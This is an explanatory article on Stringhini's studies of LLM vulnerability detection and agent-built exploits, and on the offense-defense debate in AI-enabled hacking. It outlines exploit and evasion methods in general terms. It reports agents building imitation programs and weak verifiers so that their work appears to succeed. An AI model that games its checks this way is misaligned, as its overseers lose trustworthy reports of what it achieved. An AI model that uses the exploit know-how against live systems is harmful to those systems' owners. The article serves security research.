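# Gianluca Stringhini's research and the debate over AI-enabled cyberattacks

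## Who is Gianluca Stringhini, and why does it matter whether AI can find software flaws?

Gianluca Stringhini is a computer security researcher at Boston University, where he is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and co-directs the Security Lab. He describes his approach as data-driven, in which he gathers large datasets on malicious online activity, uses them to work out how that activity operates, and builds tools to counter it. He grew up in Italy, earned degrees there and in the United States, and taught for four years at University College London. He first studied spam, malware and fraud, then turned to cyberbullying, disinformation and influence operations, which he called "more nuanced and human-driven" in a 2023 interview, Boston University's *Inside the Mind of an Internet-Safety Vanguard*. Most of his recent papers are still about how people harm each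 other online, such as by running scam websites or harassing strangers.

Two of his papers bring him into the debate over AI and cyberattacks by testing how large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text and code that answer prompts written in ordinary language, handle flaws in code. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, presented at a conference in 2024, found that the models of the day could not reliably identify security flaws. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a team of AI agents, meaning LLMs that can run commands and read files over many steps, which recreated and exploited about half of 841 publicly reported flaws. The two studies set different tasks, so their results are not a simple before and after. The earlier one asked models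 to judge whether code was flawed, while the later one gave the agents flaws that somebody had already reported.

Stringhini produced both results with other researchers. Saad Ullah, a doctoral researcher at Boston University, is first author of both papers. Stringhini is listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher in computer security papers. The first paper has six authors and the second has eight, spread over four universities, and Hammond Pearce of the University of New South Wales worked on both.

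Stringhini lists the US National Science Foundation, Google and OpenAI as supporters of his research, and OpenAI sells some of the models under test. OpenAI runs a $1 million cybersecurity grant program whose terms strongly favor practical defensive uses. At its launch the program would not consider offensive projects at all, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is launching a $1M Cybersecurity Grant Program*. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) names Ullah, Stringhini and their colleague Ayse Coskun among the recipients, for work on helping LLMs detect and fix flaws. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Genie*, the conference version of the second study, acknowledge a grant from the same program and thank four OpenAI employees. They chose two of OpenAI's models to run their system after comparing models from several companies, and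 they published the logs of their successful runs so outsiders can check the work. It is a little odd that a program for defenders helped pay for a system that writes attacks, but this has more to do with the subject than with the program, as the example below should show.

Stringhini has said very little in public about AI and cyberattacks. In the 2023 interview he spoke of adversaries who keep adapting to whatever defenses researchers develop, but he was talking about online abuse in general. Kleber (2026) reported Stringhini's views on AI in academic publishing in *Fictional Bibliographies* on June 17, 2026. Stringhini had built a tool that catches made-up citations in conference papers, and had used an AI agent to write the first version. He agreed that this was ironic, and added that he would not have had the time without AI. He has not taken a side on whether AI favors attackers in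 any interview, talk or post found so far. His contribution to that debate is his published results, and it would be wrong to attribute to him any position beyond those in his co-authored papers.

In comments to the security company ReversingLabs for its blog, Ullah conceded that tools like the team's will probably lead to faster attacks. "Defenders will have to be faster than the bad guys," he said.

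### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. A small example is CVE-2024-4340, named for its entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities in particular software. It affects sqlparse, a library (code that other programs build in) for splitting database queries into their parts. If a program passes sqlparse a deeply enough nested list, the code exceeds Python's limit on functions calling themselves and stops with an error. A program that isn't prepared for the error can crash, which cuts users off from the service, though the attacker steals nothing. This flaw falls under uncontrolled recursion in the CWE, a standard list of weakness types.

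A software flaw does no harm while nobody knows of it. One way to find flaws is code auditing, which means examining source code for vulnerabilities, by hand or automatically. A discovery can help either an attacker or a defender, since both look for the same mistakes in the same code, and AI seems to be making it more likely that they find one at about the same time. When researchers report a vulnerability privately, they usually agree to keep quiet until a fix is out. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote that separate groups using LLMs were now reporting the same issue within that quiet period. If several groups can find the same flaw before a fix is out, an attacker presumably can too.

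The next step is to write an exploit, which is code or input that makes use of the vulnerability. For sqlparse, this takes two lines that build a text from a great many opening brackets and the same number of closing ones, then pass it to the library. An attacker needs an exploit to do damage, but defenders also have uses for exploits. One written to show that a flaw is real, called a proof of concept, lets the software's maintainers dismiss false alarms, trace the cause, and test whether their repair works. Ullah and colleagues give these as reasons for producing exploits in bulk.

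A private report to the maintainers helps defenders because the maintainers can start on a fix, while a public report also helps attackers. The advisory for the sqlparse flaw explained the cause and included working exploit code. Those details help an administrator judge how urgent the flaw is, but they are at least as useful to someone who wants to crash a server.

A patch fixes a flaw but also gives away information about it. The developer of sqlparse corrected the code in version 0.5.0 and, as good practice requires, added a test to keep the mistake from returning, but that test closely resembles the exploit. When Ullah and colleagues gave their agents only the patch and a one-sentence description, without the advisory, the agents worked out the attack in nine minutes at a cost of $0.67. With the description alone, they needed two attempts, 20 minutes and $4.50.

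Only installing the patch helps defenders without also helping attackers. Everyone still running version 0.4.4 remains exposed after the patch comes out, and is in one respect worse off than before, because the instructions are now public. Attackers have also been getting faster. Google's Mandiant security team, whose figures ReversingLabs cites, put the average time from disclosure to attack at about 32 days in 2022 and five days in 2023. Those figures predate the AI systems at issue here, so AI can't explain much of the drop, but it could well shorten the time further. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, the blogger valmarelox describes a system that writes working exploits for newly published CVEs in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each, and doubts that defenders can keep counting on having days to respond.

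The delay between a patch's release and its installation also weakens a safeguard in the second Stringhini study. The team released exploits only for vulnerabilities that already had a public patch, and wrote in 2025 that this prevents attackers from using them against anyone's systems. That is true for systems whose owners have installed the patch. For other systems, the safeguard is mainly that the flaw was already public. In the same ethics statement, the team acknowledges that attackers could run the tool themselves and says it aims to "level the playing field for defenders". The statement, which Stringhini shares with seven coauthors, is the closest thing to a position on attack and defense published under his name.

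### What each side has to get done

The dispute is over uplift, the ability that a person or group gains from AI compared with the tools they already had. If attackers gain more uplift than defenders, AI shifts the offense-defense balance by making attacking easier or cheaper relative to defending. Uplift can come from AI that helps a human attacker as well as from AI that attacks by itself. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, had collected 289 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use by November 17, 2026, and classified 197 of them as cases in which AI assisted a human. The tally includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so it is a poor guide to how many attacks there were.

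The question became pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which large technology and finance companies use the model to strengthen their own defenses (WashU, 2026). It also acknowledged that the improvements that make the model better at patching vulnerabilities make it better at exploiting them. Ahmad (2026), who teaches information systems at West Virginia University, draws from this the old lesson that defenders must stop every attack, since attackers need to succeed only once.

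A simple calculation supports the saying. Suppose a product has *n* vulnerabilities, and its makers find and fix each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With 100 vulnerabilities and a success rate of 99 percent, that chance is about 63 percent, so in this model even very good defenders lose more often than not.

However, the model overstates the attacker's advantage because it assumes that he finds the remaining vulnerability and needs only one. Many intrusions require several in a row, and someone may notice any of the attempts. According to the mnemonic security podcast's *The Asymmetric Future*, an attacking agent that fails risks getting caught, while a defending agent that fails risks taking down its own business. The defender's risk may matter more in practice, because it is a reason to test every patch before installing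 it and to keep a person in charge, both of which take time.

On August 19, 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a vulnerability in PHP, the language that much of the web runs on. According to their timeline, which the programmer Simon Willison has reproduced, by August 21 they had confirmed that an outsider could run code of their choice on sites built with Drupal and WordPress, two common publishing systems, without logging in. They reported the flaw on August 24, and the next entry is PHP's acknowledgement on September 21. Going from the flaw to a working attack took two days, while the first recorded reply, which depended on people responding, took four weeks. This is only one case, so it proves little about the average.

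Defenders have advantages of their own. With commercial software, they have the source code, while outsiders must work from the finished program. This advantage disappears with open-source software such as sqlparse, because anyone can read the code. Defenders can also examine code before release and remove vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them, which I think is an advantage no attacker can copy.

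Developers have not made enough use of it so far. According to a 2022 industry survey cited in the earlier study by Ullah and colleagues, they "do not find enough bugs early enough". AI may change that. Course slides from Pomona College describe an automatic code reviewer that Anthropic released in August 2025. The company said the tool had already stopped vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own code from shipping.

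A single fix also protects everyone who updates, whereas an attacker must go after victims one by one. Correcting a flaw in sqlparse, for example, repairs every program that adopts the new version. According to the same slides, Mozilla researchers used a Claude model in February 2026 to find 22 new vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks.

All of this depends on sorting the flaws that are found. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* reports that Cloudflare, a company that shields millions of websites, found 2,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview within a month, while its program of paying outside hackers for bugs had led to 359 patches since 2014. The first figure counts flaws found and the second counts patches, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference matters because somebody has to read 2,000 reports, decide which are real and which are urgent, and write the repairs.

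False positives, meaning safe code that an auditor reports as vulnerable, give defenders many more reports to check. In a program with 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, an AI auditor might catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. It would produce 517 reports, 499 of them false. The defender would have to check every report to find the 18 real flaws, and would still miss the other two. An attacker with the same list could stop at the first report that yields a working exploit.

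## What limits did the 2024 study find in AI code auditing?

False positives like these were among the main problems Ullah and colleagues found when they tested whether LLMs could be "helpful security assistants" for developers looking for vulnerabilities. They accessed all eight models on October 7, 2023, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the results below describe older models. The team published the test, named SecLLMHolmes, for others to run on later models, and Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026) were still using it as a benchmark in March 2026.

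Ullah, Han and colleagues first posted the study in December 2023 as *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities? Not Yet*. By July 2024 they had given it its present title, which adds "Reliably" and changes "Not Yet" to "(Yet?)". The new title makes a weaker claim, since an unreliable model can still find flaws, and the question mark leaves open how long that claim would hold.

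### How SecLLMHolmes works

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model correctly labeled code as vulnerable or safe. Because a model can guess the right label by luck, SecLLMHolmes also scores the model's explanation.

The test has 228 code samples. The team wrote 48 of them by hand in C and Python, covering eight weakness types from a 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. Each type has an easy, a medium and a hard vulnerable program, each with a patched version. The easy ones are single functions of fewer than 30 lines. The hard ones combine several functions that are harmless individually but dangerous together. One of these passes a file path through `resolve_path`, a function that sounds like a safety check but only replaces spaces with hyphens.

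Another 30 samples come from real software, with a vulnerable and a patched version of the code for each of 15 CVEs in the open-source projects Linux, libtiff (an image library), gpac, and pjsip. All 15 CVEs became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Many of the files were too long for the models to read, so the team deleted the comments and all functions except the vulnerable one, its callers, and the functions it called. This cut one file from about 12,300 lines to 117.

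The remaining 150 samples are altered programs. In 84 of them, the team made changes that should not matter to a reader, such as adding blank space or giving a function a random name. The other 66 contain something misleading, such as a vulnerable function renamed `non_vulnerable_func`.

The eight models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, two Google models built on PaLM2 (chat-bison and codechat-bison), three sizes of Meta's Code Llama, and StarChat. The team tested each model on the hand-written samples with 17 different prompts. In the simplest prompt, the team showed the model the code and asked whether it contained a particular weakness. In others, the team told the model it was a security expert, defined the weakness, supplied a solved example of the same type, or laid out the steps a human expert would take.

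Every prompt named the weakness to look for, so the models only had to decide whether that flaw was present. This is much easier than auditing, where nobody knows in advance what to suspect. The models would probably have done worse in a real audit than the failures below suggest.

To score an answer, the team had GPT-4 extract the verdict and condense the reason to at most 100 words. The framework then compares that summary with a reference explanation by measuring how much their wording overlaps, measuring how close they are in meaning, and prompting GPT-4 to judge whether they agree. The reason counts as correct if at least two of the three comparisons find a match. Three security experts wrote and discussed the first 48 reference explanations, and Ullah then wrote the other 180 alone.

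### A buffer that is too small

One of the medium programs shows most of what went wrong. It replaces certain characters in a user's text with longer codes and writes the result into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory. The program reserves 4 × 32 + 1 = 129 bytes and refuses any input of 32 characters or more. This allows for each of up to 31 characters to grow to four, with a few bytes left over.

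An ampersand, however, becomes `&amp;`, which is five characters. Twenty-five ampersands fit in the buffer, taking up 126 bytes including one for the marker that ends the text. Twenty-six need 131 bytes and overflow it. The program accepts up to 31 ampersands, which need 156 bytes, so it writes the last 27 bytes past the end of the buffer. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program.

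The team ran each model ten times on this program and ten times on the patched version, using the plainest prompt and the recommended temperature of 0.2, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Codechat-bison flagged the flaw in 9 of the 10 runs, but it also flagged the patched code in all 10. At least one of its nine correct verdicts came with a wrong reason, that the program never checks the length of the input. The program does check the length, and the flaw is in what happens afterwards. In a run where the model called the program safe, its reason was that a variable keeps track of the current position in the buffer. This is true, but tracking the position doesn't stop the program from writing past the end.

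GPT-4 made the opposite error, missing the flaw in all 10 runs and correctly clearing the patched version in all 10. GPT-3.5 did the same, while chat-bison and the largest Code Llama flagged both versions every time. With this prompt, none of these five models distinguished the vulnerable program from the patched one. If the team had tested only vulnerable code, codechat-bison would have looked far better than GPT-4.

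The role that the prompt gave GPT-4 also affected its results, even though the role contained no information about the code. GPT-4 found the flaw in 6 of 10 runs when told it was a helpful assistant, but in only one when told it was a security expert.

### Where the models failed

All of the models changed their answers between identical runs on at least one test. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove most of the randomness, made three of the five models above consistent, but GPT-4 and chat-bison remained inconsistent. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, GPT-4 found the buffer flaw in 8 of 10 runs at temperature zero, so a developer who ran it once might have been told that the program was fine. The team measured consistency on only four samples, too few to show how common the problem was. The problem has persisted beyond these models, at least on difficult cases. *Silent Failures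 in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes it in a test of 50 LLMs, on CVEs selected because detection varied.

The evidence that models reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Ullah and colleagues write in the introduction that even when a model correctly identifies a vulnerability, its reasoning is "often incorrect". Across all 17 prompts, GPT-4 gave a wrong reason for only 14 of its 626 correct verdicts on the hand-written samples. The share was about 8 percent for GPT-3.5 and the largest Code Llama. These counts include correct verdicts on patched code, so the share could be higher among correctly identified vulnerabilities alone.

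The automated scoring adds further doubt. When the authors checked 100 scored reasons by hand, they found 7 in which two of the three comparisons had agreed on the wrong result. That error rate is about as large as the effect they were measuring. The authors call these errors false positives, presumably meaning that the framework accepted bad reasons as good ones. If so, the true number of wrong reasons is higher than the published one. GPT-4 also helped grade its own answers, a possible source of bias that the authors do not list among their limitations.

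The models sometimes gave correct reasoning but the wrong verdict. One hard program checks user commands for semicolons, which an attacker could use to add a second command. Chat-bison correctly identified that the program does not check for other characters that do the same job, so an attacker could still inject a command, but it classified the code as safe.

False positives on patched code were the most damaging failure for practical use of the models. In one experiment, the team gave GPT-4 two hard programs, one with a buffer overflow and one open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input such as a login form. They ran each program ten times at each of six temperatures. GPT-4 caught the flaw in all 120 runs, but it also flagged the patched versions in all 120, so a developer could not have used it to confirm that either fix worked.

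The SQL injection sample also shows that the models had trouble following data from one function to another. The standard defense is to send the query and the user's input to the database library separately, so that the library treats the input purely as data. In the patched program, one function prepares the query and the input, and another passes them on. None of the models recognized this, and GPT-4 reported that the program builds its query out of unchecked input. As printed, the sample does bundle the query and the input into a single argument, which the library would probably reject. That would be a bug, but it wouldn't let an attacker in, so GPT-4's verdict was still wrong.

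Names and familiar library functions also misled the models. With the plainest prompt, renaming a vulnerable function `non_vulnerable_func` turned a right answer into a wrong one on 9 of 12 samples each for codechat-bison and the largest Code Llama. The renaming did not mislead GPT-4 with that prompt, but other changes did. When the team added a harmless call to `strcat`, a C function with a reputation for being unsafe, to the buffer program, GPT-4 classified the program as unsafe but attributed the problem to `strcat` instead of the real flaw. When they added `strncat`, which programmers consider safer, GPT-4 classified the program as safe even though the flaw was still there.

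In the 2024 study, changing names or adding library functions could produce wrong answers in 26 percent of cases for PaLM2 and 17 percent for GPT-4. Blank space alone made chat-bison reverse its verdict on the buffer program. With its best example-based prompt, GPT-4 kept all its right answers after the 84 harmless changes but lost 10 after the 66 misleading ones.

A model may lose few right answers to harmless code changes only because it gives the same answer to everything. The largest Code Llama, given the plainest prompt, also lost none, but it tended to flag patched code whatever the code looked like.

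### From hand-written samples to real software

Better prompts raised the scores on the hand-written samples, and GPT-4's score rose a lot. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 48, counting only prompts for which the model answered every question. Half of the samples are patched, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 24.

| Model | Plainest prompt | Best prompt |
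|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 36 |
| chat-bison | 22 | 37 |
| codechat-bison | 26 | 31 |
| Code Llama (largest) | 29 | 31 |

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did barely better than a model that never read the code, but with its best prompts it was right about 90 percent of the time. Part of the gain came from making the models work in steps. For example, one easy program tries to read from a file without checking whether it opened. GPT-3.5 reported no problem when asked plainly, but it found the missing check when prompted to summarize the code, pick out the risky parts and examine each one.

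The score of 43 slightly overstates GPT-4's ability, because the team chose the best prompts using results from these same 48 samples. But four different prompts reached 43, so the score didn't depend on one lucky prompt.

The gains largely failed to carry over to the harder test of 15 real CVEs. Every model, including GPT-4, got several cases wrong, and the models often flagged code that developers had already fixed. All four of GPT-4's best prompts contained solved examples, but such examples stopped helping on real software, even though they showed the same type of weakness. The authors suggest that the models could not apply what an example showed to an unfamiliar codebase. The prompt that held up best gave no examples and told the model to follow an expert's steps, but the authors judged even this insufficient for real use.

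Trimming the real files may have helped the models by pointing them to the few functions that mattered, which an auditor would normally have to find in thousands of lines. But it may also have hurt them by removing useful context, such as a safety check several calls earlier in the program.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Ullah and colleagues concluded that the leading LLMs were not yet ready for use in vulnerability detection. This is hard to dispute for the models they tested, because a reasonable number of failures on fair questions is enough to show that a tool is unreliable, and the study found plenty. The exact percentages are less reliable. The reviewers who accepted the paper worried that 15 real CVEs were too few and that the 150 altered programs among the 228 samples could bias the measurements. Ullah and colleagues replied that comparable work had used 12 CVEs. They had also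 needed flaws that were newer than the models' training data, belonged to the right weakness types and had good patches, and few met all three requirements.

The researchers also acknowledged leaving out many programming languages, weakness types and kinds of difficulty. They warned that tests of newer models might need newer CVEs. The training data for a model trained after 2023 may include information about the original 15, so a high score could reflect memory more than skill.

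Other gaps come from the study's design. The models could read code and answer questions about it, but they could not run it. Running the buffer program on an input of 31 ampersands under a standard memory checker would have exposed the overflow that GPT-4 missed ten times in a row. The models also could not use the scanners and debuggers that human auditors rely on, or search a whole repository (a project's full collection of code) for the place where a value comes from. The study gives no scores for human reviewers or conventional scanners on the same samples, so it cannot show whether either would have served a developer better.

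The team also never asked a model to write an exploit, and no human attackers took part. They tested whether LLMs could assist developers, which is a strict standard because a developer has to act on the answers. The experiment did not measure whether the same models, with the same error rates, would have been of any use to an attacker.

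## Which of those limits have later systems overcome?

Stringhini's second study was partly a response to the first. Ullah and colleagues cited two of the 2024 findings as reasons for the design of CVE-Genie, the team of AI agents that recreates reported vulnerabilities. Because models had struggled with long, complicated inputs, the researchers split the work among agents that each receive only the information they need. They also added critics, agents that only look for mistakes in the other agents' work, because models had reasoned badly about security.

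### How CVE-Genie works

CVE-Genie passes a CVE entry through four modules. One of the paper's worked examples is a flaw that let anyone delete a stored dataset in the web application lunary without logging in.

The first module gathers information. It downloads the latest vulnerable version of the software, the public description, the patch and any advisory, and an agent summarizes these for the other agents. The second module rebuilds the software. For lunary, one agent read the project to work out what it needed, and another installed a real database and started the server. The third module produces the exploit, in this case a deletion request sent without a login. The fourth writes a verifier, a script that runs the exploit and reports success only if the attack worked. Lunary's verifier puts a dataset in the database, runs the exploit, and checks whether the dataset is gone. The whole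 run took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

The critics are necessary because the agents take shortcuts. When an agent could not install a program, it sometimes built a simplified imitation instead, and an exploit that works on an imitation does not show that the real program is vulnerable. Agents also installed the newest version of a library, in which the developers had already fixed the flaw. For the sqlparse flaw, the first verifier only searched the output for the name of the expected error, which an exploit could print without triggering the flaw. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a verifier that checked whether the error came from inside sqlparse.

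Feedback worked better on small mistakes than on large ones. In trials, agents usually added a missing check after one round of criticism, but some were still building imitation projects after five.

### What it reproduced

The team ran CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. It reproduced 428 of them, about 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The paper cites an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours each. The count of 428 is based on the system's own checks. The team examined 50 of those reproductions by hand but gives no error rate.

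No public proof of concept existed for 231 of the 428, so the agents had to work out the attack from the code and other public information. It is hard to tell how much this held them back. For the 25 most common weakness types, the paper's figures add up to a success rate of 56 percent with a proof of concept and 43 percent without. But only about half of the 841 CVEs lacked one, so 231 successes would mean that the system did better without a proof of concept across the whole set. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

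To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team took 15 CVEs that the full system had reproduced consistently and removed one part at a time. The system reproduced only 5 of the 15 without feedback loops and 8 without the verifier's critic, with the other critics left in place. A single agent running OpenAI's o3 model with all the same tools reproduced none. Because the team chose CVEs on which the full system had a perfect record, results could only stay the same or get worse. Ordinary variation between runs may therefore explain part of the smaller drops, but it can't plausibly explain the drop to zero.

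The team also tested how much CVE-Genie depends on good documentation. The system reproduced 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities without the advisory, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description.

All of these results come from two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Newer models would probably do better, but they take some of the same shortcuts. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five more recent models only a CVE number and asked them to reproduce 30 flaws in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. Only 8 of the 150 pairings of model and flaw succeeded, and in 45 percent of runs the agent simulated the vulnerability instead of attacking the real software. Firmware is an unusually hard case because it often will not start without the device it was written for.

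CVE-Genie's agents work only through text commands, so they struggle to reproduce flaws that require clicking through a graphical interface, and they cannot use a proof of concept published as a video. They reproduced 163 of 224 CVEs in libraries and frameworks, but only 6 of 34 in desktop applications and 1 of 13 in blockchain and financial software.

CVE-Genie does not show that AI can discover unknown flaws, because it starts from reported ones. A flaw's description alone can reveal a lot. The one for sqlparse, for example, identified the function to attack and the kind of input that breaks it.

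Ullah and colleagues published the system's code as well as its results. They argue that their work levels the field for defenders, who lack realistic collections of vulnerable software on which to test their scanners and patching tools. As a safeguard, they included only patched CVEs, but this restricts only the published exploits. The tool itself reproduced most of the 15 test CVEs without seeing a patch, so somebody else could run it on a flaw that has no fix yet.

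### Working on real software

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of SecLLMHolmes on the strongest models of late 2026, so the evidence on whether later systems have overcome the 2024 limits comes from other tests. The clearest progress is on real software, where GPT-4's gains from better prompts had mostly disappeared.

The usual measure is CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from past flaws in 188 open-source projects. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the agent gets a program's source code and a description of the bug, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The reference page *CyberGym* gives scores of 51 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 83 percent for its later Mythos Preview.

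*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) cited a score of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, running in Anthropic's Claude Code agent. The best closed models can probably do better, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the leading closed models.

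CyberGym, like SecLLMHolmes, still tells the agent what to look for. Tian and colleagues set a task much closer to real auditing. They collected 40 JavaScript applications, averaging about 37,000 lines of code, each with a known vulnerability disclosed only after the tested models were released. Four agents audited each application with web search turned off. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found all 40 vulnerabilities, and the other three agents found between 62.5 and 87.5 percent. The 2024 models had got several of the 15 real cases wrong on a much easier task.

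### False positives

Progress on false positives has been slower. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 Python functions, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. One agent planned the investigation while another searched the whole repository for evidence. The models wrongly flagged between 28 and 45 percent of the patched functions. They judged both versions correctly in 30 to 42 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing at random.

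One of their examples shows why this is difficult. A function for publishing draft documents checks whether the user has permission to publish, but not whether that permission applies to the particular draft. The patched version passes the draft to the same check. A model given only the function could easily classify either version as safe. Telling them apart requires examining how the rest of the project handles permissions.

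More code does not always help, though. When Sun and Meng gave one of the models the search tools directly, without a second agent to filter the results, it flagged 64 percent of the patched functions. They suspect the model had too much raw code to handle, which would be a version of the long-context problem from 2024.

The agents in the November 2026 JavaScript study did better, though the study measured false alarms differently. About 78 percent of the flaws that Claude Code reported were real, as were 82 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex agent, but only 38 percent of those from ZCode, an agent running GLM-5.3. The study did not include patched versions of the programs, so it does not show whether these agents can confirm that a fix works, which GPT-4 failed to do in all 120 attempts.

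For some kinds of flaw, running the program eliminates almost all false positives. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for memory errors, such as buffer overflows. A cheap model reads every file and suggests possible flaws, many of them wrong. A stronger model then takes the most promising ones and tries to build an input that triggers each. The system reports a flaw only if a memory checker catches the error while the program runs, and Hou, Wang and colleagues counted no false positives among its reports.

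This approach needs an automatic way of recognizing success. Memory checkers provide one for memory errors, but there is no equivalent for a missing permission check, which is why CVE-Genie has to write a new verifier for each CVE. Running the program also can't show that code is safe, because even if one input fails to crash a patched program, another might.

### Wrong reasons and changing answers

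Newer models still reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models, from small open ones to Grok-4, on 114 real vulnerabilities and their patches. The models were right in only 2,394 of 4,560 answers (52.5 percent), and about 30 percent of those correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The actual flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which Claude described as "good practice". GPT-4 made a similar mistake in 2024, when the researchers added a call to the safe-looking `strncat`. A developer who followed Claude's explanation would probably have changed the wrong line.

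Sun and Meng report even higher shares for their two-agent system, where 32 to 55 percent of correct detections had a flawed explanation, depending on the model. In 2024, GPT-4 gave wrong reasons for only 14 of 626 correct verdicts. The difference doesn't mean that models have become worse, because the newer studies use real code instead of short hand-written programs and count an explanation as wrong if it describes a plausible flaw other than the documented one.

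A working exploit shows that something is broken even if the model explains it wrongly, which makes the wrong explanation less harmful. But it doesn't show that the model understood the flaw. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on security agents, makes the more general point that completing a task does not show whether an agent used the evidence faithfully.

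Inconsistent answers are also less of a problem when a program can check them. CVE-Genie failed to reproduce some CVEs at first, mostly because the software hadn't installed properly, but succeeded on a fresh attempt. Its total of 428 includes every CVE it reproduced in at least one of three attempts. A developer who got conflicting verdicts from GPT-4 had no comparable way to tell which was right.

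### Code that misleads

Code changes that don't affect what a program does can still mislead models. *SoK* (2025) reports that superficial changes fooled the detectors it tested, and that a model's accuracy on ordinary code did not predict how well it would resist such changes. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs by renaming variables and adding code that does nothing. They scored models out of 100 for finding flaws and explaining them correctly, and Grok-4's score fell from 69 to 24. When the prompt named the type of weakness, the score fell only from 93 to 73.

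The strongest current agents are harder to fool, but Tian and colleagues still fooled them. They wanted to protect JavaScript programs, which developers often distribute as readable source code, by hiding flaws that the developers haven't found yet. Their system, AntiAgent, repeatedly altered 40 programs with known flaws and kept the changes that made a detection agent miss those flaws. It then turned the changes into general rules and applied them to 40 separate test applications. The altered applications passed all 10,062 of their original tests, and every known exploit still worked.

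One of these applications was ua-parser-js, a widely used library that identifies a visitor's browser. It doesn't limit the length of one input, so an attacker can send a very long text that takes a very long time to process. AntiAgent added code that strips certain characters from the text and later puts them back. Codex had found the flaw in the original code, but in the altered version it treated the text as already cleaned and reported nothing.

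| Agent and model | Known flaws found, original | Known flaws found, altered | Reports that were real, original | Reports that were real, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 100% | 45% | 78% | 49% |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1-sol | 87.5% | 35% | 52% | 41% |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70% | 27.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1-sol | 62.5% | 30% | 82% | 59% |

Simple tricks no longer cause such large drops. Renaming alone lowered Codex's detection rate only from 62.5 to 55 percent, whereas in 2024 a misleading function name reversed most of the correct answers from some models. The larger drops in the table came from changes that AntiAgent had selected because they fooled an agent, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary code would do the same. Warning Codex that the code might be disguised raised its detection rate from 30 to 37.5 percent. When the researchers also described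 the kinds of disguise and removed comments and unused code, the rate reached 42.5 percent, still well below Codex's result on the original programs.

### Finding unknown flaws

The 2024 study did not test whether models could discover new vulnerabilities, but by late 2026 it is clear that they can. Hou and colleagues ran their system on seven open-source projects that had each been continuously tested by automated tools for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown memory flaws for about $300 in total, and the maintainers fixed ten of them within about two weeks. One of the flaws had been in the image library OpenEXR for ten years. The system used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which were not Anthropic's strongest models, so dividing the work well can make up for some lack of ability.

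The strongest models have found far more vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released a model that its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find flaws and confirm that an attacker could exploit them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. A Claude model had searched the same browser in February and evidently missed many flaws.

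Models have also become much better at writing exploits. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same setup. Scores depend heavily on the test, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, while the more specialized GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5 percent of a similar test called ExploitGym.

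Later systems still fail on many harder targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, though some of the challenges can be solved using a known vulnerability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none in the top category, which Irregular calls elite.

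## Do the results show that AI helps attackers more than defenders?

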